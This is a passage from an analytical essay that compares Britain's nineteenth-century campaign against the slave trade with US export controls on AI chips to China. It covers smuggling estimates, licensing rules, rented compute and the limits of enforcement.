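Denmark banned its slave trade before Britain did. Its 1792 law took effect ten years later (Martins 2019, *An Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade*).

The United States passed its ban in March 1807, without a long popular campaign like the one that preceded the British Act. Historians disagree about how well the ban worked. Martins quotes the historian W. E. B. Du Bois as saying it "came very near being a dead letter", whereas Martinez thinks imports had effectively stopped within a decade. *Blind Justice* confirms that smugglers kept bringing Africans into the South after 1808. But American planters needed imports less than Cuban or Brazilian planters did, because births among enslaved people in the United States exceeded deaths. Planters in newly settled areas could buy enslaved people from older states, which made the ban easier to accept.

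France moved more slowly. Martins dates its abolition of the trade to 1818 (after an earlier ban in 1815) and finds that enforcement was weak or non-existent for years. Ships under the French flag appear in the voyage database as late as 1864. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1848, which removed any remaining legal market for captives there. France made that decision itself, though British pressure had played some part earlier, through the 1831 search agreement.

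The French and American cases show that an importing country could close its market without British warships in its harbours. But closing a market did not stop a country's merchants from supplying others. American ships carried captives to Cuba and Brazil long after the United States had stopped most of its own imports.

### Did Britain end 80 percent of the trade?

Kaufmann and Pape claim that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the slave trade, and that independent French and American decisions eliminated the rest. They credit Britain with ending the trade to Brazil and Cuba because both governments acted "under British coercion". They do not show how they calculated the 80 percent figure.

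If the 80 percent is measured from the trade before 1807, it must also include Britain's own withdrawal. British ships carried 52 percent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Britain deserves credit for ending its part in the trade, but it did so by passing a law for its own subjects, which is little evidence of whether it could force other countries to stop.

The 80 percent may instead consist only of Brazil and Cuba. The result would then depend on how much credit Britain is given for each. Brazil received about 37,500 people a year between 1831 and 1850, and Cuba about 26,400 a year between 1859 and 1861. Dividing the 80 percent in the same proportions gives roughly 47 percentage points for Brazil and 33 for Cuba.

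| Britain's share of the credit for Brazil | Britain's share of the credit for Cuba | Share of the trade that Britain eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 80% |
| All | Half | 63% |
| All | None | 47% |
| Half | Half | 40% |
| Half | A quarter | 32% |

The years 1859–61 were a peak for Cuba. If we use the 1850s average of about 12,000 a year instead, the 63 percent becomes 70 percent and the 32 percent becomes 35 percent.

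Giving Britain all the credit is easier to defend for Brazil than for Cuba. In Brazil, ministers changed course within days of a clash with a British warship, though they also needed a state strong enough to enforce the law. In Cuba, Britain had pressed for enforcement since 1817, but the decisive shift came when the United States changed sides. Giving Britain about one third to two thirds of the credit therefore fits the evidence better than giving it 80 percent.

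Even this range depends on what "credit" means. If the Brazilian trade would have continued after 1850 without British force, and would also have continued if Brazil's government had been too weak to enforce the law, then British force and Brazilian enforcement were both necessary to end it. Dividing the credit in half is a convenient way to recognise both causes, but it does not measure how much each contributed. Someone asking whether British coercion was necessary could still give Britain full credit for ending the Brazilian trade, while someone asking whether coercion was enough by itself should give it none.

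### Slave-grown sugar in the British market

The Sugar Act of 1846, passed a year after the Aberdeen Act, opened the British market to sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba. British consumers would soon buy more of this sugar while the navy was trying to make captives more expensive for planters.

Before the Act, British import duties kept most foreign sugar out of British shops. From early 1845 the duty on slave-grown sugar was 63 shillings per hundredweight (112 pounds), compared with 14 shillings for sugar from British colonies. Merchants still brought Cuban and Brazilian sugar to Britain, but sold it on to continental Europe. Sugar output in the British West Indies fell after forced apprenticeship ended there in 1838, and the price in Britain rose to its highest level in twenty years. The Act immediately cut the duty on foreign sugar to 21 shillings and made it equal to the colonial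 duty by 1854.

Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition to the Act, warned that it would stimulate the slave trade. Some supporters accepted this in exchange for cheaper food for workers. Others replied that people on the Continent would eat slave-grown sugar whatever Britain did, or that free workers would prove more efficient than slaves in direct competition. The Commons passed the Act by 265 votes to 135.

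*The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (Absell 2025, *Journal of Economic History*) tested some of these predictions. Absell collected monthly sugar prices in London and import volumes in Liverpool for ten producing countries from 1840 to 1853. The duties changed several times and by different amounts for colonial and foreign sugar, so Absell could estimate how much of each change was passed on to buyers, after allowing for differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same month.

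For foreign sugar, buyers received about 90 percent of each duty cut and producers about 10 percent. The buyers' share is an upper limit because it assumes that importers did not increase their margins. For colonial sugar, producers kept 76 percent of each cut. Absell estimates that British consumers' total gain was worth between 31 and 43 percent of their earlier sugar consumption.

That estimate looks too high. To calculate the gain from foreign sugar, Absell multiplies its share of spending (24 percent of all imports) by the proportion of the cut that reached buyers (0.91) and the size of the cut (1.58). The last figure is on a logarithmic scale and means that the price including duty fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. But the duty before the Act was about 227 percent of the untaxed price, so even abolishing it would have reduced the price including duty only to about 31 percent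 of its earlier level. The 1.58 may measure the fall in the duty instead of the price that buyers paid. By the same method, the immediate cut from 227 to about 90 percent gives a gain from foreign sugar of 7 to 12 percent, compared with Absell's 21 to 34 percent for all the cuts up to 1852.

The Act also reduced the deadweight loss, which is the value lost when the duty prevented worthwhile purchases. Absell estimates this reduction at 29 to 41 percent of the value of sugar imports. In the Liverpool data, 95 percent of the reduction came from trade with Brazil and Cuba. The effect on the whole British economy was tiny, between a loss of 0.15 percentage points and a gain of 0.05, because Britain lost income from its trade with the West Indies.

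The price that foreign planters received matters more for the slave trade. Absell estimates that a 1 percent cut in the duty raised the price of foreign sugar before duty by 0.1 percent, so the first cut, from 63 shillings to 21, would have raised it by about 12 percent. A British consul in Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil, reported that the price rose by about 25 percent and that sugar exports rose from 40,000 to 61,000 tons, though he also credited a good harvest.

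If a worker's sugar sells for 12 percent more and the cost of keeping the worker does not change, the worker is worth at least 12 percent more to the planter. The Sugar Act could therefore have cancelled most of the patrols' effect on sugar planters, if Gladstone was right that this effect was like a tax of at most 10 or 15 percent. It would have offset much less of the patrols' effect on Brazilian coffee planters.

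Absell compares slave imports to Bahia and Pernambuco before and after the Act, but does not estimate the Act's effect on slave imports. The article finds that imports were 994 people a year higher in 1846–51 than in 1840–45. It also gives the total difference as 12,780, but 994 a year for six years is only about 6,000. The comparison cannot isolate the Act's effect, because the earlier period includes the slump of the early 1840s and the later one includes the rush to buy captives before the navy cut off supply. In Cuba, a hurricane in 1846 reduced both sugar exports and slave imports. Both grew again in the 1850s, and Absell thinks the open British market contributed, which is a plausible guess.

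### What buyers did when imports stopped

Banning slave imports does not end demand for slaves. The Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, is a clear example because Britain banned slave imports there in 1807 but left slave ownership and sales legal until the 1830s. The colony had been under Dutch rule from 1803 to 1806, so its farmers probably did not expect the ban.

Martins used tax records from two districts for 1787 to 1829, with nearly 100,000 observations of individual households. Farmers in Stellenbosch grew grapes and grain, which took a lot of labour. Those in Graaff-Reinet, on the frontier, mostly kept sheep and cattle and could more easily hire local Khoisan people, whom settlers had pushed off much of their land. When the ban raised slave prices, the livestock farmers would be expected to give up slavery faster.

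The two districts instead responded similarly. The 2019 paper finds that the average number of slaves per farm was stable or fell slightly after 1807, while the wealthiest farmers kept acquiring more. The later version of the study, *Capital and Coercion* (Martins 2025), finds that households in both districts kept accumulating slaves, but more slowly than before. These findings are compatible because individual households could add slaves as they grew richer while new and poorer households kept the average down.

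Without legal imports, owners relied on births and on buying from one another. Households that left the tax records sold their slaves to those that remained. Martins argues that owners valued enslaved people as financial assets as well as workers. In a colony with few banks and little capital, owners could rent them out or borrow against them. This would explain why even households of middling wealth, which probably made little profit from slave labour on their farms, did not sell when prices rose.

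The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Martins infers it mainly because other theories predict a difference between the two districts that does not appear in the data. The ban also applied to both districts, so neither can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. Nor did the ban completely cut off the supply, because the navy brought captives from seized ships to the Cape, where officials bound them as apprentices. But the rise in prices is good evidence that demand for slaves continued after the ban. A smuggler who reached the Cape could have sold captives for more than before 1807, so the ban depended on British officials continuing to enforce it in the colony's ports.

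## What is known about American enforcement of AI chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the AI chips and compute that Chinese companies can get. Smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand chips to China since then, but China still has a small share of the world's compute. It is much harder to tell how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI, partly because Washington has repeatedly tightened and loosened them.

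### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its earlier controls covered chipmaking tools and specific companies such as Huawei, but the October 2022 rules applied to every chip above certain technical limits. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

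| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required to send advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to more chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing; never enforced | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
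| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restriction; China then limits H20 imports | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences required for overseas data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | Tighter |

The United States loosened its controls in January 2026, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, gained most. In December 2025 President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had officials judge each application for such sales instead of presuming refusal. Shipments of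 a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent American laboratory had to test samples, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of refusal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

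Few of these chips seem to have reached mainland China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first H200s in August 2026 but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

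Sales of $2.4 billion are hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, the price smugglers' suppliers have charged for the similar H100, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the stored chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Either way, by late 2026 Beijing was holding back the licensed trade more than Washington was.

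The latest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply significant compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold, according to Morrison Foerster, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

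### The supply chain and its dependence on allies

Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, are American companies, and chip designers almost everywhere rely on American design software. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, argues in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that this gives the United States significant leverage over who can get the best chips.

The designers hire other companies to make their chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, AI companies planning to expand cite chip manufacturing capacity as their main bottleneck, and a Broadcom executive has said that TSMC is reaching its limits. A Chinese buyer shut out of TSMC's factories therefore has few alternatives abroad.

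TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. Japanese companies supply other essential tools. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly and comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung.

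Nvidia then sells the chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished servers to data centres and cloud providers, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Cloud providers rent out compute over the internet, so an engineer in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia. Most known smuggling takes place after the chips leave Nvidia, when they may change hands several times.

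The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods made in other countries with American technology. TSMC obeys because it cannot easily do without that technology. But the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and American officers cannot search a warehouse in Singapore or Malaysia without local permission. The November 2026 rule combines unilateral enforcement against foreign firms with pressure on their governments. Under it, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American licensing system.

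### How many chips smugglers delivered

Smuggling began on a small scale. In October 2023 the think tank CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. In a later CNAS study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated the number for 2024 at about 140,000. They multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sold. Both inputs are very uncertain, so the estimate ranges from 20,000 to 800,000.

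Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, made two estimates and combined them. The first adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, and allows for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, following Grunewald and Fist, estimates sales by dealers inside China. Epoch AI measures the result in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one.

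| Estimate | Years | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria, ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates overlap, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's second method uses Grunewald and Fist's assumptions. Only Epoch AI's list of missing chips is largely independent evidence, and two cases account for 89 percent of it.

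The larger case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers, containing about 80,000 chips, to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million of servers arrived there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has shown that the missing chips, about 50,000, went to China.

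The first method depends heavily on guesswork, as a rough calculation shows. The listed cases total 282,000 H100-equivalents. If three quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and everything in the smaller cases reached China, that makes about 190,000, or 150,000 after Epoch AI's usual allowance for false reports. The true total is then about 610,000 if investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, 190,000 if they find 80 percent, and 1.5 million if they find 10 percent.

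Epoch AI bases its central assumption, that a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Still, the second method gives a median of about 700,000, close to the first method's 530,000, so a total in the hundreds of thousands is more likely than one in the tens of thousands. Chinese official records show only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026) searched them and found records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

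### Prosecutions and the dispute over Nvidia

These studies estimate how much smuggling becomes known. They cannot give an interdiction rate, because Epoch AI leaves out shipments that it knows failed to get through. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments, but by then the chips are already running in China. In the Supermicro case, BIS stopped shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

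American prosecutors have brought a growing number of cases (Fortune, 2026). One involved the company Hao Global and 1,776 H100s, which the plea deal indicates reached China. Police in Singapore also arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to Quartz. The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that buyers in China may legally receive and resell restricted chips if they pay the import duties.

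The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chips that can report their location, argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The bureau has also had to process licences for sales to China. In recent months its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. According to a BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that the bureau then issued. The bureau therefore no longer sets policy alone.

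Companies do much of the checking. Nvidia inspects some customers' data centres, and exporters must find out who their buyers are. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report by the think tank CSIS, argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect because smugglers combine several tactics. CSIS proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies with digital records.

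Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. He argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, but Kessler publicly contradicted him. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that senators of both parties questioned him about the diversion and its effect on national security.

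Megaspeed was central to the hearing. Huang said that he learned of a government investigation into the company in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after Megaspeed staff refused to let Nvidia inspect some boxed servers. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he also said that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a smuggler and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was an intelligence asset and that he had given her no sensitive information.

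Huang's testimony matters as evidence because he had a commercial interest in denying the problem, but it does not improve estimates of the problem's size or show that Nvidia broke the law. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained the company had complied with export controls. Lawmakers signalled that their investigation would continue, and the committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

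Nvidia now offers software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. If it works, it would make a missing shipment easier to notice, but it would not reveal whether a Chinese customer was using a chip that was in its proper place in Malaysia.

### Black-market prices

In three of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s resold for similar amounts, which work out at about $48,000, $50,000 and $52,000 per chip, including the server. The manufacturer's price was $37,500 in the first case and $25,000 in the third, so the markups were 28 and 106 percent. Epoch AI puts resale prices generally at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

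If this markup only compensated smugglers for risk, they would have to be losing a third to a half of their shipments. Some of it surely does compensate for risk, but brokers also take a share at each stage, and buyers will pay extra for a scarce product. The markup is therefore an upper limit on how much seizures and prosecutions add to smugglers' costs.

Whatever the cause of the black-market price, a Chinese company that pays double gets half as much compute for the same chip budget, and it may get no warranty or technical support. Most companies could get compute in other ways, so the black-market price is a limited guide to the cost of training a model in China.

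### Rented compute and Chinese chips

The H20 ban of April to July 2025 is the clearest example of displacement. Chinese dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those three months, and the Blackwell B200 was the most sought after. Epoch AI converts these sales to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s since 2024, or roughly 44,000 a quarter if spread evenly over five quarters. Smuggling could therefore have replaced much of the lost supply, although some of the smuggled chips would have entered China without the ban.

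Renting was a larger outlet than smuggling, and mostly legal. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in an overseas data centre if it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a prohibited purpose. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be increasing China's compute by more than 60 percent. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 60 percent increase would be about 1.2 million, nearly twice the median estimate for smuggling. King had to assume the share, however, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

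The November rule addresses this gap but had been in force for only two weeks when Huang testified. It exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data centre has to know what its customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies. The rule also requires a licence only if the exporter or data centre knows about the Chinese customer, which gives dishonest companies a reason not to ask who the customer is.

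Chinese-made chips are another substitute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Excluding H20s leaves about 1 million. That total still includes other legal imports, so Chinese factories must have supplied less than 1 million. James reports that domestic chips had taken over much of the Chinese market by August 2026. They meet demand that Nvidia used to serve, but the number sold does not show whether they are as fast or reliable as Nvidia's.

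Chinese companies can also try to have their own designs made abroad. C4ADS lists weak screening by overseas chip factories among the gaps in the controls. The November rule makes it harder for designers based in restricted countries to show that an advanced chip falls outside the limits. Factories in China have to work without ASML's most advanced machines. Because chips are small enough to smuggle in a crate, the controls on tools may constrain Chinese output for longer than the controls on chips.

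### What the controls cost

The main measurable cost is lost sales. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban of April 2025, and Nvidia's licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the autumn quarter of 2026. The fall in sales overstates Nvidia's loss, because TSMC's capacity was limited and Nvidia could sell many of the same chips elsewhere. It also includes sales that Beijing blocked.

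The government earns money when it permits exports. H200s come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing, and importers pay a 25 percent tariff on them. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, it raised about $600 million in one quarter. Critics of the licensing policy see this as a conflict of interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the committee that people in the administration stood to make money from sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

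The controls also burden foreign companies and governments. Samsung and SK hynix must now renew American licences for their Chinese plants every year, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. American partners and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences across most of the world, before the American government dropped it. The November rule brings licensing back for five countries, and a buyer in Singapore now faces restrictions that an American company's data centre nearby can avoid by filing reports.

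### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The best Chinese models are not far behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is the strongest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months.

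Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi, although Amazon can buy any chips it wants. Differences in skill, spending and strategy can therefore produce a larger gap than Kimi's. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider than public tests show.

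Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, which takes far less compute than making the same discoveries first. They also trained on chips they had bought legally, smuggled or rented. A shortage of compute may limit how many experiments a company can run, or how many customers it can serve, more than it lowers the score of its best model.

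Supporters of the controls have stronger evidence in China's small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, comparable to what one American company, xAI, had at the time. That is about a third of China's stock but only 3 percent of the world's, which puts China's share at around 9 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China's total stock, which would raise its share to about 13 percent.

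Companies also applied to send 3.4 million chips to China in 2026, more than the country's estimated stock of H100-equivalents. Some applications may have overlapped, and some buyers may have asked for more than they needed in case they got only part of their order. Even so, Chinese companies would probably have bought many more American chips if both governments had let them.

Critics who want looser controls argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Kessler defended the H200 licences by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", the Bureau of Industry and Security reported in January 2026. China's shift to domestic chips supports the critics' warning. But Beijing continued that shift after Washington had offered it nearly 900,000 better chips, which weakens the argument that American sales would keep China dependent. Earlier controls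 may have persuaded Chinese leaders that relying on American chips was too risky. If so, the loosening in 2026 came too late to test the argument fairly.

Critics who want tighter controls point to smuggling, renting and the H200 licences. They say the policy has never had a fair test, because the United States left renting, the largest legal gap, open for four years. If King's estimate is right, the size of that gap supports them, since Chinese companies were renting more restricted compute than smugglers had brought in. Closing it will depend on data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere reporting customers who pay them well.

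## Which lessons carry over to chips and compute

A finding about the suppression campaign applies to chips only if the conditions behind it still hold. Chip smugglers, like slave traders, can profit even if some shipments are seized, and they can change a company's name about as easily as a slave captain changed flags. But a few manufacturers make nearly all advanced AI chips, while slave traders bought captives from many sellers along thousands of miles of coast. China is also far stronger than Brazil was in 1850, and it is learning to make its own chips.

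| Condition in the slave trade | Does it hold for chips? | Effect on chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Many sellers on a long coast | No for manufacturers, yes for resellers | Makes them easier |
| Ships changed flags cheaply | Yes, through shell companies and rented compute | Makes them harder |
| Planters had no adequate substitute for captives from Africa | Only partly, because Chinese chips are improving | Makes them harder over time |
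| Britain could coerce the largest importing state | No | Makes them harder |
| Britain had banned its own trade first | No | Makes a worldwide limit harder |
| British governments kept the policy for decades | Not so far | Makes them harder |

### Cutting off supply at the source

The navy chased ships because Britain could not stop dealers from selling captives on shore, though it tried. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, the abolitionist MP Thomas Fowell Buxton wanted treaties with African rulers, trading posts and model farms to replace the slave trade. The government doubted the plan but needed humanitarian votes in Parliament, so it sent an expedition up the Niger. Fever struck the crew and the model farm failed. At Lagos, Britain took ten years to gain control of a single port. It installed a more cooperative ruler in 1851, intervened again in 1853 and annexed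 the port in 1861.

An American official who wants to cut off AI chips can start with one company, Nvidia, whereas no company or government had that kind of control over the supply of captives. In November 2026 Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that month it reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

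*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is a good means of regulating AI because it has properties no other input to AI shares. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* disagrees, arguing that governments cannot enforce limits on AI as they do on nuclear materials because AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy. That is true of data, algorithms and talent, but much less true of the most advanced chips.

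Concentrated manufacturing helps less in controlling chips after their first sale. Nvidia says it cut off the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2025, but Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips presumably came from other sellers or from earlier orders. Anyone trying to stop such sales has to watch many resellers, as the navy had to watch many ports.

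A small group of suppliers also has to stay united. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee that agreed lists of banned goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares CoCom with the chip controls, describes how the Japanese firm Toshiba first refused to sell advanced milling machines to Soviet buyers, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. A Leningrad shipyard then used Toshiba's machines to make quieter propellers for submarines.

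### Shell companies and rented compute

Slavers gained so much from changing flags because Britain's powers over a ship depended on its nationality, which was cheap to change. Export controls have a similar weakness when they depend on a buyer's identity. Some Chinese firms on the American list of restricted companies dissolve and reopen under another name. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites American officials who said that a shell company takes "mere days" to set up, while exposing it may take years.

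Rented compute is harder to intercept than a ship under a false flag. A slaver with American papers still had to carry captives to Cuba, and a cruiser could meet it on the way. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad brings nothing through customs, so enforcement depends on the data centre.

The American rule of November 2026 responds by considering where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explains. A large company cannot move its headquarters as easily as a captain could raise another flag. But a front company with hidden owners can still pass for a Singaporean customer, much as a Spanish slave ship could pass for an American one.

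Britain took four years to act against the Portuguese flag and 24 to gain the right to search American ships. The United States took four years to restrict chip renting, which was quicker than most of Britain's responses, but Nvidia released at least two new generations of chips in that time.

American law also reaches further than British law did, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with its technology. None of its partners has a comparable rule, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that the United States was also the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control re-exports during the Cold War. The United States therefore has wide legal powers but, like Britain, does much of the policing alone.

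### Chips that China can make for itself

After Brazil closed its market to captives from Africa, planters could not fully replace them with free workers or enslaved people bought from other provinces. A shortage of American chips, by contrast, gives China a reason to make its own.

SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits, so it used older ones. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an SMIC chip more advanced than the export controls were supposed to allow. SMIC gets fewer usable chips from each batch than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Chinese companies also link many weaker chips together. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Using more chips costs more and takes more electricity, but the company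 can still train its model.

Better software weakens the controls too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that progress in hardware and software keeps lowering the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability. A country with too few chips to train today's best model may therefore have enough to train an equally good one a few years later. Britain's patrols did not have this problem, because the number of captives a planter needed did not steadily fall.

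Chinese chips do not yet seem to meet demand. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 servers with A100s, an Nvidia chip about five years old, tripled in price on the Chinese black market to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were adapting gaming chips for AI work. Buyers would have little reason to pay so much for old equipment if they could easily get good Chinese chips. So substitution is more a limit on how long the controls can work than evidence that they have already failed.

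### A rival that can retaliate

British warships changed Brazilian policy because half of Brazil's revenue came from trade and no other country would help it. China is much harder to coerce. It supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium, and has repeatedly restricted mineral exports in response to American controls. In 2025 Washington again allowed sales of H20 chips and chip-design software, reportedly in return for Beijing relaxing its limits on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Britain's treatment of the United States and France is a closer parallel, because Britain gave way when either country objected strongly enough to British searches.

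China can also put pressure on the countries whose help the United States needs. CoCom's members did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Soviet bloc and still argued over the restrictions. China, by contrast, is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean firms follow the American rules, but South Korea has not passed its own export control law against China.

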